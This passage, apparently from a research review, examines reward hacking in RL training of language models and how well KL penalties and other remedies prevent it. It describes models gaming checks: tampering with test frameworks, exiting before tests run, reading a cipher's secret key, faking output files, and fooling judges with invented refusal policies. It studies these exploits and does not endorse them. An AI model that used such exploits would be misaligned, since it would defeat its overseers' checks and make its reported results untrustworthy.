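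With best-of-n, the cautious ensembles showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, and final gold scores improved by as much as 75% over single proxies. With PPO, ensembles reduced the decline in gold reward but did not remove it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a beta of 0.01, which caused no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a beta of 0.2 to stop the decline, and its final gold reward was clearly lower. If a KL penalty acts like early stopping, a penalty strong enough to stop the policy before its peak would produce this outcome. But Coste and colleagues compared final scores, not scores at equal KL, so their experiment is consistent with the early-stopping result but does not test it. The five models in their ensemble were also trained on the same labels, so they can share a mistake.

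The evidence against a pure early-stopping account comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). They start from the premise that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change to a reply greatly raises its score. Real quality seldom changes so abruptly, so such a peak is probably an error in the proxy. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, which favors regions where small changes to the policy have little effect on its reward. To implement this, the software computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to correct the update. In one set-up this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the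 replies took 7.4 seconds.

In one experiment on AlpacaFarm instructions, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method for each model size and stopped all runs early based on their win rate. The table shows the share of replies that the judge preferred to a reference answer.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
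|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty raised the win rate at every model size, by 8.6 points for the largest. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little, because the unregularised runs stopped early too. Differences from the 2022 set-up may explain the gain. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO with one update per batch, so it lacked PPO's indirect limit on how far the policy moves, and the penalty was part of the loss instead of the reward. The runs were also not compared at equal KL. The result is still a good reason to take the warning about hyperparameters seriously.

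Reference resets keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. On Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, though they made no difference for the strongest of the four models tested. When Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold score against KL for the Pythia model, no fixed beta matched the resets, even though in theory the best policy after i rounds is the one that a single round with beta divided by i would produce. The gold score therefore depended on the course of training as well as on KL.

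Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using another model of the same size as a weak judge to grade the answers. Without regularisation, true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a run with a smaller policy, the unregularised model learned to raise its grades by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous outputs, whereas text is discrete, and the method could lead a policy towards a region where the proxy reward is flat but wrong.

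### Remedies against the best checkpoint

If a KL penalty can at best stop a run at the right moment, other remedies must be compared with the best checkpoint of an ordinary run as well as its degraded final checkpoint. Two experiments from 2026 allow both comparisons.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the directions in which the weights move. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and decompose the resulting change in each weight matrix into directions, ordered by size. During reinforcement learning they keep only the part of each gradient along the largest of these directions. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems with a planted loophole, and the researchers measured true reward on versions of the problems without the loophole. Ordinary training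 reached a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps. All runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, which evidently did not prevent the hacking.

Restricting the weights requires clean data beforehand. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead respond to hacking after it appears. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's replies with their scores and may write a new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favor. A smaller model checks all replies against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the reply's score by half a point. Penalties that no longer apply drop off the list. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counselling and on stories, and estimated true quality with external benchmarks.

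| Task and measure | Ordinary run, best | Ordinary run, end | With remedy, best | With remedy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a loophole, true reward (directional alignment, ten directions) | 0.505 | 0.00 | 0.541 | 0.510 |
| Counselling, MindEval score (evolving penalties) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench score (evolving penalties) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

On the mathematics problems, nearly all of the advantage comes from avoiding the later collapse, since perfect early stopping would have achieved 0.505 of the 0.541. Gradient regularisation fell to 0.39 in the same test after one pass through the data and to zero after two, so despite its success elsewhere, it does not work against every kind of hack. The evolving penalties improved more clearly on the best checkpoint, by about 6% in counselling and 5% in stories. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and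 graded the counselling benchmark, so its grades may have favoured its own corrections. Scores from a second grader, Kimi K3, showed the same decline in the run without penalties. Neither experiment varied the strength of a KL penalty, so neither directly tests the early-stopping result.

Reward hacking in these runs produced verbal habits more than gibberish. Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

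One can also repair the reward model. The law of Gao and colleagues predicts a large benefit from doing this repeatedly. Splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add b·d·log k to the gold reward. In the illustrative example, four rounds would raise the gain at 148 nats from zero to about 6.8. The prediction assumes that distances in d add up and that every new reward model is as good on the policy's new texts as the first was on the old ones. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits they had found, then ran the reinforcement learning again. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, mostly because of new habits. Retraining had barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%.

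When new labels are used to correct a reward model, the choice of texts to label may matter more than their number. A reward model can score typical replies correctly but overrate a few rare ones, which a random sample of the policy's replies will seldom include. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose collecting labels by envelope sampling. This method samples from the policy that would result from optimising the uncorrected reward model, with extra weight on that policy's less probable outputs.

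One experiment demonstrated the problem on trivia questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Because each question had only two permitted answers, the researchers could calculate the optimum of the KL-penalised objective exactly. With a beta of 0.25, the error rate at that optimum was 37.7%. This rate follows from the objective itself when the judge is wrong about rare answers, so a training accident or badly tuned run could not have caused it. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, while the same number of labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

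A second experiment used clinical notes and a judge that scored them for complete documentation, with only eight labelled notes for revising the judge's instructions. When the eight notes came from the original model, 19.8% of the trained policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When they came from the envelope, 1.0% did, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model. These experiments also leave beta unchanged and correct the judge.

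### What a simulated judge leaves out

The gold score only approximates what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They measured the gap between proxy and gold scores, but could not measure the gap between gold scores and human intent. Their appendix contains an example of the second gap. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling found the right answer, a sponge, which received a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 sampling returned a rambling sentence about potholes, which was wrong but received a higher gold score of 0.55.

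Simulated preferences are also more consistent than human ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the reply with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, however small the difference. Random label flips, as in the experiment with ensembles, only partly correct for this, because people also make systematic errors, such as rewarding an answer that merely looks careful. The proxy and the gold model may also share weaknesses because their architectures and training are similar. Comparing their scores would not reveal those weaknesses, and the same is true of Bai and colleagues' two reward models. In the clinical-note experiment, the reference judgments of which notes were acceptable came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not a physician.

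A capable policy may learn to deceive the gold judge as well as the proxy. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that their laws might break down for stronger ones. Liu and colleagues observed something close to such manipulation when they trained policies against judges that reason before scoring. The policies earned very high gold scores with a fixed strategy. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The strategy worked on gpt-oss-120b, whose scores had been used to train the judges, and also on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model using it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gold scores did not reveal the strategy, which the researchers discovered by reading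 the replies.

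## Mathematical results on what the KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

Each experiment so far covers a few models and a few values of beta. Some questions about the KL penalty have exact answers, because a short formula gives the policy that maximises the penalised objective. We can use this formula to calculate which exploits a given beta prevents. There are also theorems describing reward errors that the penalty cannot control at any value of beta.

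### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the proxy reward of a reply y. The optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the penalised objective turns it into

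E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximises the objective.

Suppose that all ordinary replies to a prompt score 0, that one exploit scores 2, and that the reference writes the exploit once in a million attempts. The formula then gives these results:

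| β | exp(2/β) | Share of outputs that are the exploit | KL to the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 620,000 | 38% | 4.6 |
| 0.14 | 1.6 million | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.10 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The exploit makes up half of the outputs when exp(2/β) equals one million, which happens at β = 2/13.8 ≈ 0.145. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 would therefore take the exploit from occasional outputs to nearly all of them. In general, the exploit reaches half of the outputs when β equals its reward advantage divided by log(1/p), where p is its probability under the reference model.

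The penalty holds back rare replies whether they are good or bad, because the formula depends only on a reply's probability under the reference and its proxy reward. A correct proof that the reference finds once in a million attempts, and that also scores 2, gets the same share of the outputs as the exploit. A trick that the reference uses once in a hundred attempts takes over at a much higher beta, 0.43. At a beta of 0.2, the trick would make up more than 99% of the outputs, while the proof, considered separately, would make up about 2%.

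### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief, or posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the evidence is that probability itself, and the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on writing something inoffensive. This policy raises the probability of a text that is 90% likely to be inoffensive by nine times as much, relative to the reference, as that of a text that is 10% likely. With β = 0.5, the evidence counts twice, so the factor is 81.

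Under this interpretation, errors in the reward model act as false evidence. With a beta of 0.1, wrongly scoring one response 2 points above another counts as evidence of about 485 million to one for the higher-scored response.

The Bayesian reading also explains how the penalty preserves variety, as Ziegler and colleagues intended. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring text, or several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It results from the objective itself and would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect training, unlike the policy collapse of a failing run.

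Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of a target distribution from the task of approximating it. The reward can define the wrong target, or training can fail to approximate the target. Their account is little help in choosing beta, however, and they note that it does not explain why reward rose with the square root of KL in the runs of Bai and colleagues.

### The frontier of reward against KL

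Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, used the formula to calculate the highest proxy reward that any policy can reach at a given KL. The derivation takes two averages of the log-ratio log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Over the optimal policy's replies, the average is KL(π* ‖ π_ref). Over the reference's replies, it is −KL(π_ref ‖ π*). Subtracting the second average from the first removes Z and leaves

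reward gain = β · [ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. For the exploit at a beta of 0.1, the two terms are 13.77 and 6.19 nats. Multiplying their sum by 0.1 gives a gain of 1.996, which is 99.8% of the 2 points, as expected.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' result agrees with the square-root rule when rewards are normally distributed, although they present it as a correction of that rule. If rewards under the reference policy have a standard deviation of σ, the optimal policy raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). This gain equals σ√(2·KL), the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues used. For other reward distributions, the frontier between reward gain and KL has a different shape.

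The gain also equals the covariance, over the reference's replies, between the reward and the factor exp(r/β)/Z. Researchers can therefore estimate the frontier before training by sampling replies from the reference and scoring them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on safety prompts. Their estimates usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt, but more slowly when β was small. Best-of-n was close to the frontier for every n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

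Such estimates tend to miss rare exploits. The researchers drew 10,000 replies per prompt, and a sample of that size has only a 1% chance of containing a reply that the reference model produces once in a million attempts. The predicted curve would therefore usually omit the exploit in the example, even though that exploit dominates the true optimum at a beta of 0.1.

The frontier concerns the proxy reward, so a policy can lie exactly on it and still be worthless. Monteiro Paes and colleagues study hacking by comparing the policy optimal for the proxy reward with the policy optimal for the gold reward. The proxy-optimal policy is the gold-optimal policy with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(error/β) and then renormalised. The error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. An overestimate of 0.5 multiplies a reply's odds by 12 when β is 0.2 and by 148 when β is 0.1. Halving β squares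 the factor, so small errors matter much more under a weak penalty. An error that is the same for every reply cancels out.

The same analysis supports averaging several reward models. If their errors are bounded and average to zero across training runs, the loss of gold reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. The result does not cover mistakes that all the models share, which are a risk in the ensemble of Coste and colleagues.

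### When errors have heavy tails

Reward models can make very large errors about replies that labellers seldom compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, demonstrate this with three replies whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first reply with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. Under the usual model of preferences, the third reply wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the scores that fit the data best put the third reply infinitely far above the first, because any finite lead would give the observed result a probability below 1. Real training stops long before that point, but it always moves the scores in that direction. Their remedy gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions, which keeps one unlucky comparison from pushing a score to an extreme.

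In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what the KL penalty can do when the proxy reward occasionally contains enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. The penalty's effect depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows, among the reference model's replies. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The distribution of incomes is a familiar example, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

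The first theorem states that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. One construction raises the total probability of all replies that score above a high threshold t, keeping their relative proportions, and slightly lowers all other probabilities to compensate.

Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The mean error is then 2. Errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in a hundred million and an average size of 20,000. A policy that moves 0.1% of its outputs into this region gains 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 points of mean reward. Its KL is

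0.001 · log(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

With a beta of 0.1, the penalty for this gain of 20 points is about 0.001. Raising the threshold t increases the gain per nat of KL. With t at one million and the same 0.1% of outputs, the gain is 2,000 points and the KL is 0.02 nats. If only 0.001% of outputs are above that threshold, the gain is again 20 points, but the KL falls to 0.00015 nats. This pattern holds for every value of beta. The formula for the optimal policy also does not apply, because Z is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum.

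The true reward hardly changes. In the example, 99.9% of the outputs follow the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has a light tail, its mean returns to the reference's level as KL goes to zero. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. It is catastrophic in that optimisation brings no true benefit, however high the proxy reward gets. The theorem applies to language models because each text corresponds to a single sequence of tokens, so suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution over texts.

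The result is much more favourable for light tails. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then the mean of V under the optimal policy grows without limit as beta goes to zero. In a simplified version of the argument, the factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and because V and X are independent, the second part doesn't change the distribution of V. The error therefore increases the KL, but the true reward rises exactly as much as it would without any error at that beta. If V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, its mean under the optimal policy is 1/β, or 5 at a beta of 0.2.

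Kwa and colleagues obtained a similar contrast, under slightly stronger assumptions, for a process that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, so the weakness is not specific to KL.

### Do these conditions hold in practice?

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

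Random samples reveal little about extreme values, so the researchers also ran a search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. With the same KL, a policy could instead write only texts whose scores are in the top 1 in 630,000. The KL penalty would therefore be effective at deterring exploits, at least those that this search could find.

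A light-tailed proxy reward suggests that the error is light-tailed too, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. But if errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, reward models should not be open to overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues had often observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true reward. In their example, the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A proxy reward of 10 is then most likely to come from a mediocre reply with a large positive error, because a reply with no error would need a true reward ten standard deviations above the mean. As the threshold on the proxy reward rises, the average true reward of replies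 above it levels off at no more than 1.

The most doubtful assumption behind the favourable theorem is that the reward model's errors are independent of a reply's true quality. In earlier experiments, replies with repetitive templates, needless refusals and superfluous brackets scored highly because the reward model overrated these features, which also made the replies worse.

The unfavourable theorem also requires a heavy-tailed reward distribution, which real systems cannot strictly have. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues reply that a distribution can behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. A developer can rule out their result by limiting the reward to a fixed range. For a reward between 0 and 1, a standard inequality implies that a policy with a KL of 0.01 nats can gain at most about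 0.07. However, limiting the reward does not prevent hacking at larger KL, since the one-in-a-million exploit had an advantage of only 2 points. Limits can also distort the goal itself. For example, an agent that trades shares would no longer have a reason to avoid enormous losses.

A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post presenting the same theorems, raised another objection. A policy can learn to produce extreme rewards only if some occur during training, the commenter argued, and such outliers would be trivial to spot. The numbers in the example support this. A run with two million replies has only a 2% chance of including an error above 10,000 before the policy changes. Its largest error would typically be in the low thousands, which stands out when the average is 2. The post's author called the criticism fair and changed the description of detection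 from "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was future training methods whose rewards people cannot inspect.

Kwa and colleagues are cautious about how often their result would occur, because the policies they construct are one family among many with high reward, and training might well find others in which both the reward and the KL grow. They expect more trouble when a controller holds KL at a target, as in the runs of Ziegler and colleagues. Their argument, which rests on a toy model rather than a proof, is that once rare hacks supply most of the proxy reward, the policy gains more proxy reward by using the available nats to make the hacks more extreme than by using them to improve ordinary replies.

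### Penalties that grow faster

If the logarithm in KL makes very rare replies too cheap, a natural remedy is a penalty without it. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1,

where the average runs over the policy's replies. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. When the one-in-a-million exploit takes 2.2% of outputs, KL is 0.19 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 464.

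Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this quantity. They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the reference's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

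true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

The proof removes the part of the proxy that the true reward predicts. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the mean of this remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

Because the guarantee holds for any error with the given correlation, it soon becomes weak. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rewards are normally distributed, best-of-4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations at a χ² of 1.29, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44. Best-of-64 has a KL of only 3.2 nats, but it raises the proxy by about 2.3 at a χ² of 31, and the guaranteed gain is negative. If the true reward were also normal, the real gain would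 be about 1.9. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases, for every correlation between 0 and 1, in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive guarantee.

A chi-squared penalty still depends only on how rare an output is under the reference policy. With a penalty of λ · χ², where λ sets the strength, the optimal ratio π/π_ref grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. At λ = 0.1, the probability of the exploit with an advantage of 2 rises from one in a million to eleven in a million, and so does that of the equally rare correct proof. The chi-squared penalty protects better against rare exploits than a KL penalty does, but it also prevents the policy from learning good answers that the reference almost never produces.

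The chi-squared theorem requires rewards with finite variance, so it still covers some heavy tails. An error whose tail falls as 1/t³ meets this condition, although KL fails there. If the tail falls as 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the construction of Kwa and colleagues makes χ² vanish as well. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves related guarantees for Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). Its bounds cover tails such as exp(−√t), which are heavy enough to defeat KL, but not tails that fall as a power of t. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on individual tokens, penalties from this family kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did.

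The blog post also mentions capping the probability ratio itself. If no reply can become more than a thousand times as probable as it is under the reference, the one-in-a-million exploit can make up at most 0.1% of outputs, whatever its score. In the example where errors exceed t with probability 1/t², the cap limits the mean error to about 63.

Chi-squared also measures how much comparison data a policy needs. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons between replies from the reference. The number of comparisons needed to compete with a given policy grows with its coverage coefficient, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's replies, which equals 1 + χ². If a policy always writes a reply that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, its coefficient is a million. Huang and colleagues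 prove that adding a chi-squared term to the objective achieves this scaling for every policy at once, and that KL alone does not. Their method is a one-line change to an offline algorithm, so the result does not directly apply to online training.

The reward model itself can also be trained to be pessimistic, giving low scores to replies unlike its training data. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but PPO with a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty.

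### Where a policy goes, and not only what it does

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a second change, which is to compare the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only their choices in each situation, so it can stay small even when small changes add up to a large effect. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its choices, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

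Their experiments tested both changes, using a large reward model as the true reward for the language model. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength.

| Penalty | Language model | Glucose control, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on choices | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on choices | 16.94 | −74.8 |
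| KL on occupancy | same as on choices | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | same as on choices | −47.6 |

For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. Nearly all the benefit came from using any penalty. In glucose control, switching to occupancy made a large difference, while the choice between KL and chi-squared made a small one. The researchers also picked the best penalty strengths by true reward, which a developer could not measure.

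Using the occupancy measure has no advantage in ordinary language-model training. Only one sequence of tokens can lead to a given text, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of KL are equal in this case. They expect a difference for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because the environment's responses also determine which situations arise. Using the occupancy measure does not solve the problem of heavy tails, since Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to KL between occupancy measures.

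### From optimal policies to trained ones

Most of these theorems describe the best policy for an objective or show that a certain policy exists, but training may never reach that policy. In a run of two million replies to one prompt, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about twice if the policy did not change. A run with a beta of 0.1 could therefore end with a policy that almost never uses the exploit, even though the optimal policy uses it in 99.8% of its outputs. PPO and GRPO fall below the frontier, which confirms that trained policies can be far from optimal.

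Slow discovery is not reliable protection, because an update on one reply also changes the probability of similar replies. For example, rewarding one superfluous bracket makes replies with several brackets more probable, so the policy can reach a very rare exploit through a series of milder ones. The formula for π* does not describe such paths or the order in which a policy learns good and bad habits, and early stopping depends on that order.

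*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses the policy during gradient training instead of at the optimum. One step of the proof limits how fast the variance of the penalised reward among replies can grow, and this limit holds for longer when the initial variance is smaller. The one-in-a-million exploit adds only 0.000004 to the initial variance, so it contributes very little to the training signal at first. Because the log-ratio in the penalty goes to minus infinity as the policy's probability for a reply goes to zero, the proof also has to show that the penalised reward stays within fixed limits for long enough.

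The theorems also assume that training follows the gradient of the stated objective. Some common ways of computing the KL penalty give a biased gradient, so training with them may lead to a different policy than the one the theorems describe.

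## Training on automatic checks, with and without the penalty

Most of the exploits described so far relied on errors in a learned reward model. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace that model with a program that checks whether the policy's final answer matches a known one, or whether its code produces the expected outputs on test inputs. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

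An answer checker does not extrapolate, so distributional shift does not make its reward less accurate. It gives the answer 42 the same mark whether or not the reasoning before it resembles the reference policy's texts. This weakens the original reason for the KL penalty, which was to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. The reward also has a maximum of 1, which rules out the enormous errors that cause catastrophic Goodhart. Lambert concludes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and that the penalty now plays a smaller role. But a check covers only what its author thought to test. If the tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a function that returns three stored answers will pass.

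### How common loopholes are

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, used GPT 5.6 Sol to audit such checks in 14,601 tasks. Gemini-3-Pro had written the tasks, each with its own test program, for agents that work in a computer terminal. GPT 5.6 Sol judged the tests too weak to enforce a correct solution in 76.4% of the tasks. In another 10.9%, the agent could find the answer or the tests among the files it started with. Only 7.7% had no apparent fault. The researchers had the same model repair most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest, but they report no second review, so some weak tests may remain.

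A policy will not necessarily exploit a weak test. Even before the repairs, training on these tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate benchmark, from 41.9% to 57.2%, so the policy evidently learned real skills from flawed tests. In a light check of the trained model's benchmark runs, the researchers also found two clear cases of shortcuts. In one, the agent was asked to break a cipher and imported the secret key from the cipher's own code. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files under the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero.

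Some exploits are much harder to find than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. One of the harder ones is to alter the test inputs, which works when the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives the submitted code. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used the others more often whether or not they were prompted to hack, while Qwen models did so only when prompted to.

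An exploit of this kind earns the same reward as a correct solution, so a rising pass rate can mean that the policy is learning to program or that it is learning to exploit the tests. Developers must use stricter tests or read the code to find out which.

### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) tested the penalty on tasks with planted loopholes. It repeated an Anthropic study using open models and competition programming problems. The model could pass without solving a problem if its code returned an object that counts as equal to anything, ended the program with a success signal before the tests ran, or added a file that made the test software report every result as a pass. The prompt described these three loopholes and told the model not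 to use them.

Passing the tests earned 4 points, and using the required format for reasoning earned 1. The researchers chose problems so hard that the model solved fewer than 2% of them without an exploit. On most problems, an exploit was the only realistic way to earn the 4 points.

The experiments covered four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, with the weight of the KL penalty (beta) set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All the models learned to exploit the tests at most of these values, though the largest did so less consistently. A wider set of runs with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model included a beta of 0.1. Lower values led to faster and more consistent exploitation, so the penalty had some effect.

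In a June 2026 follow-up, Golechha, Black and Bloom again compared training with no penalty to training with a beta of 0.02. They used three random seeds for Olmo-3-32b and one run per setting for Qwen-2.5-32b. The models learned to exploit the tests with and without the penalty. The penalty made their written reasoning a less reliable account of what they were doing.

Both posts plot hacking rates as curves over training, without giving final percentages in the text. The text describes the rates at betas of 0 and 0.02 as similar for a pair of March runs with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. This is good evidence that a penalty of this size does not prevent exploitation, but it does not show whether the penalty lowers the final rate by a few points.

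The formula for the optimal policy predicts this result. With a reward advantage of 4 points and a beta of 0.02, the penalty could hold back only exploits whose probability under the reference is below e^−200. Algorithms like GRPO usually divide rewards by their standard deviation within a group of replies. For a pass-or-fail reward, this can shrink the advantage to 2 points but no further, which raises the threshold to e^−100. A few words of code that the prompt has just described are still far more probable than that. To hold back an exploit that the reference produces once in a thousand attempts, beta would have to be about 2/log 1000 = 0.29, more than fourteen times the value in the experiment. This estimate is rough because it assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the software computes the penalty exactly.

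Raising beta would not have shifted the policy from exploits to honest solutions either. An exploit and a solution earn the same reward, so the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference does, whatever the value of beta. If the reference exploits a problem once in 100 attempts and solves it once in 10,000, the optimal policy exploits it a hundred times as often as it solves it, and a large beta makes both rare.

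Training also can't reinforce an exploit until the policy produces it. In another part of the March experiment, the researchers left the loopholes out of the prompt and first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes. These models used the loopholes very rarely, while models that had not been trained on the documents never did. Reinforcement learning with a beta of 0 then made the behaviour regular in both Olmo models, but in neither of the GPT-OSS models.

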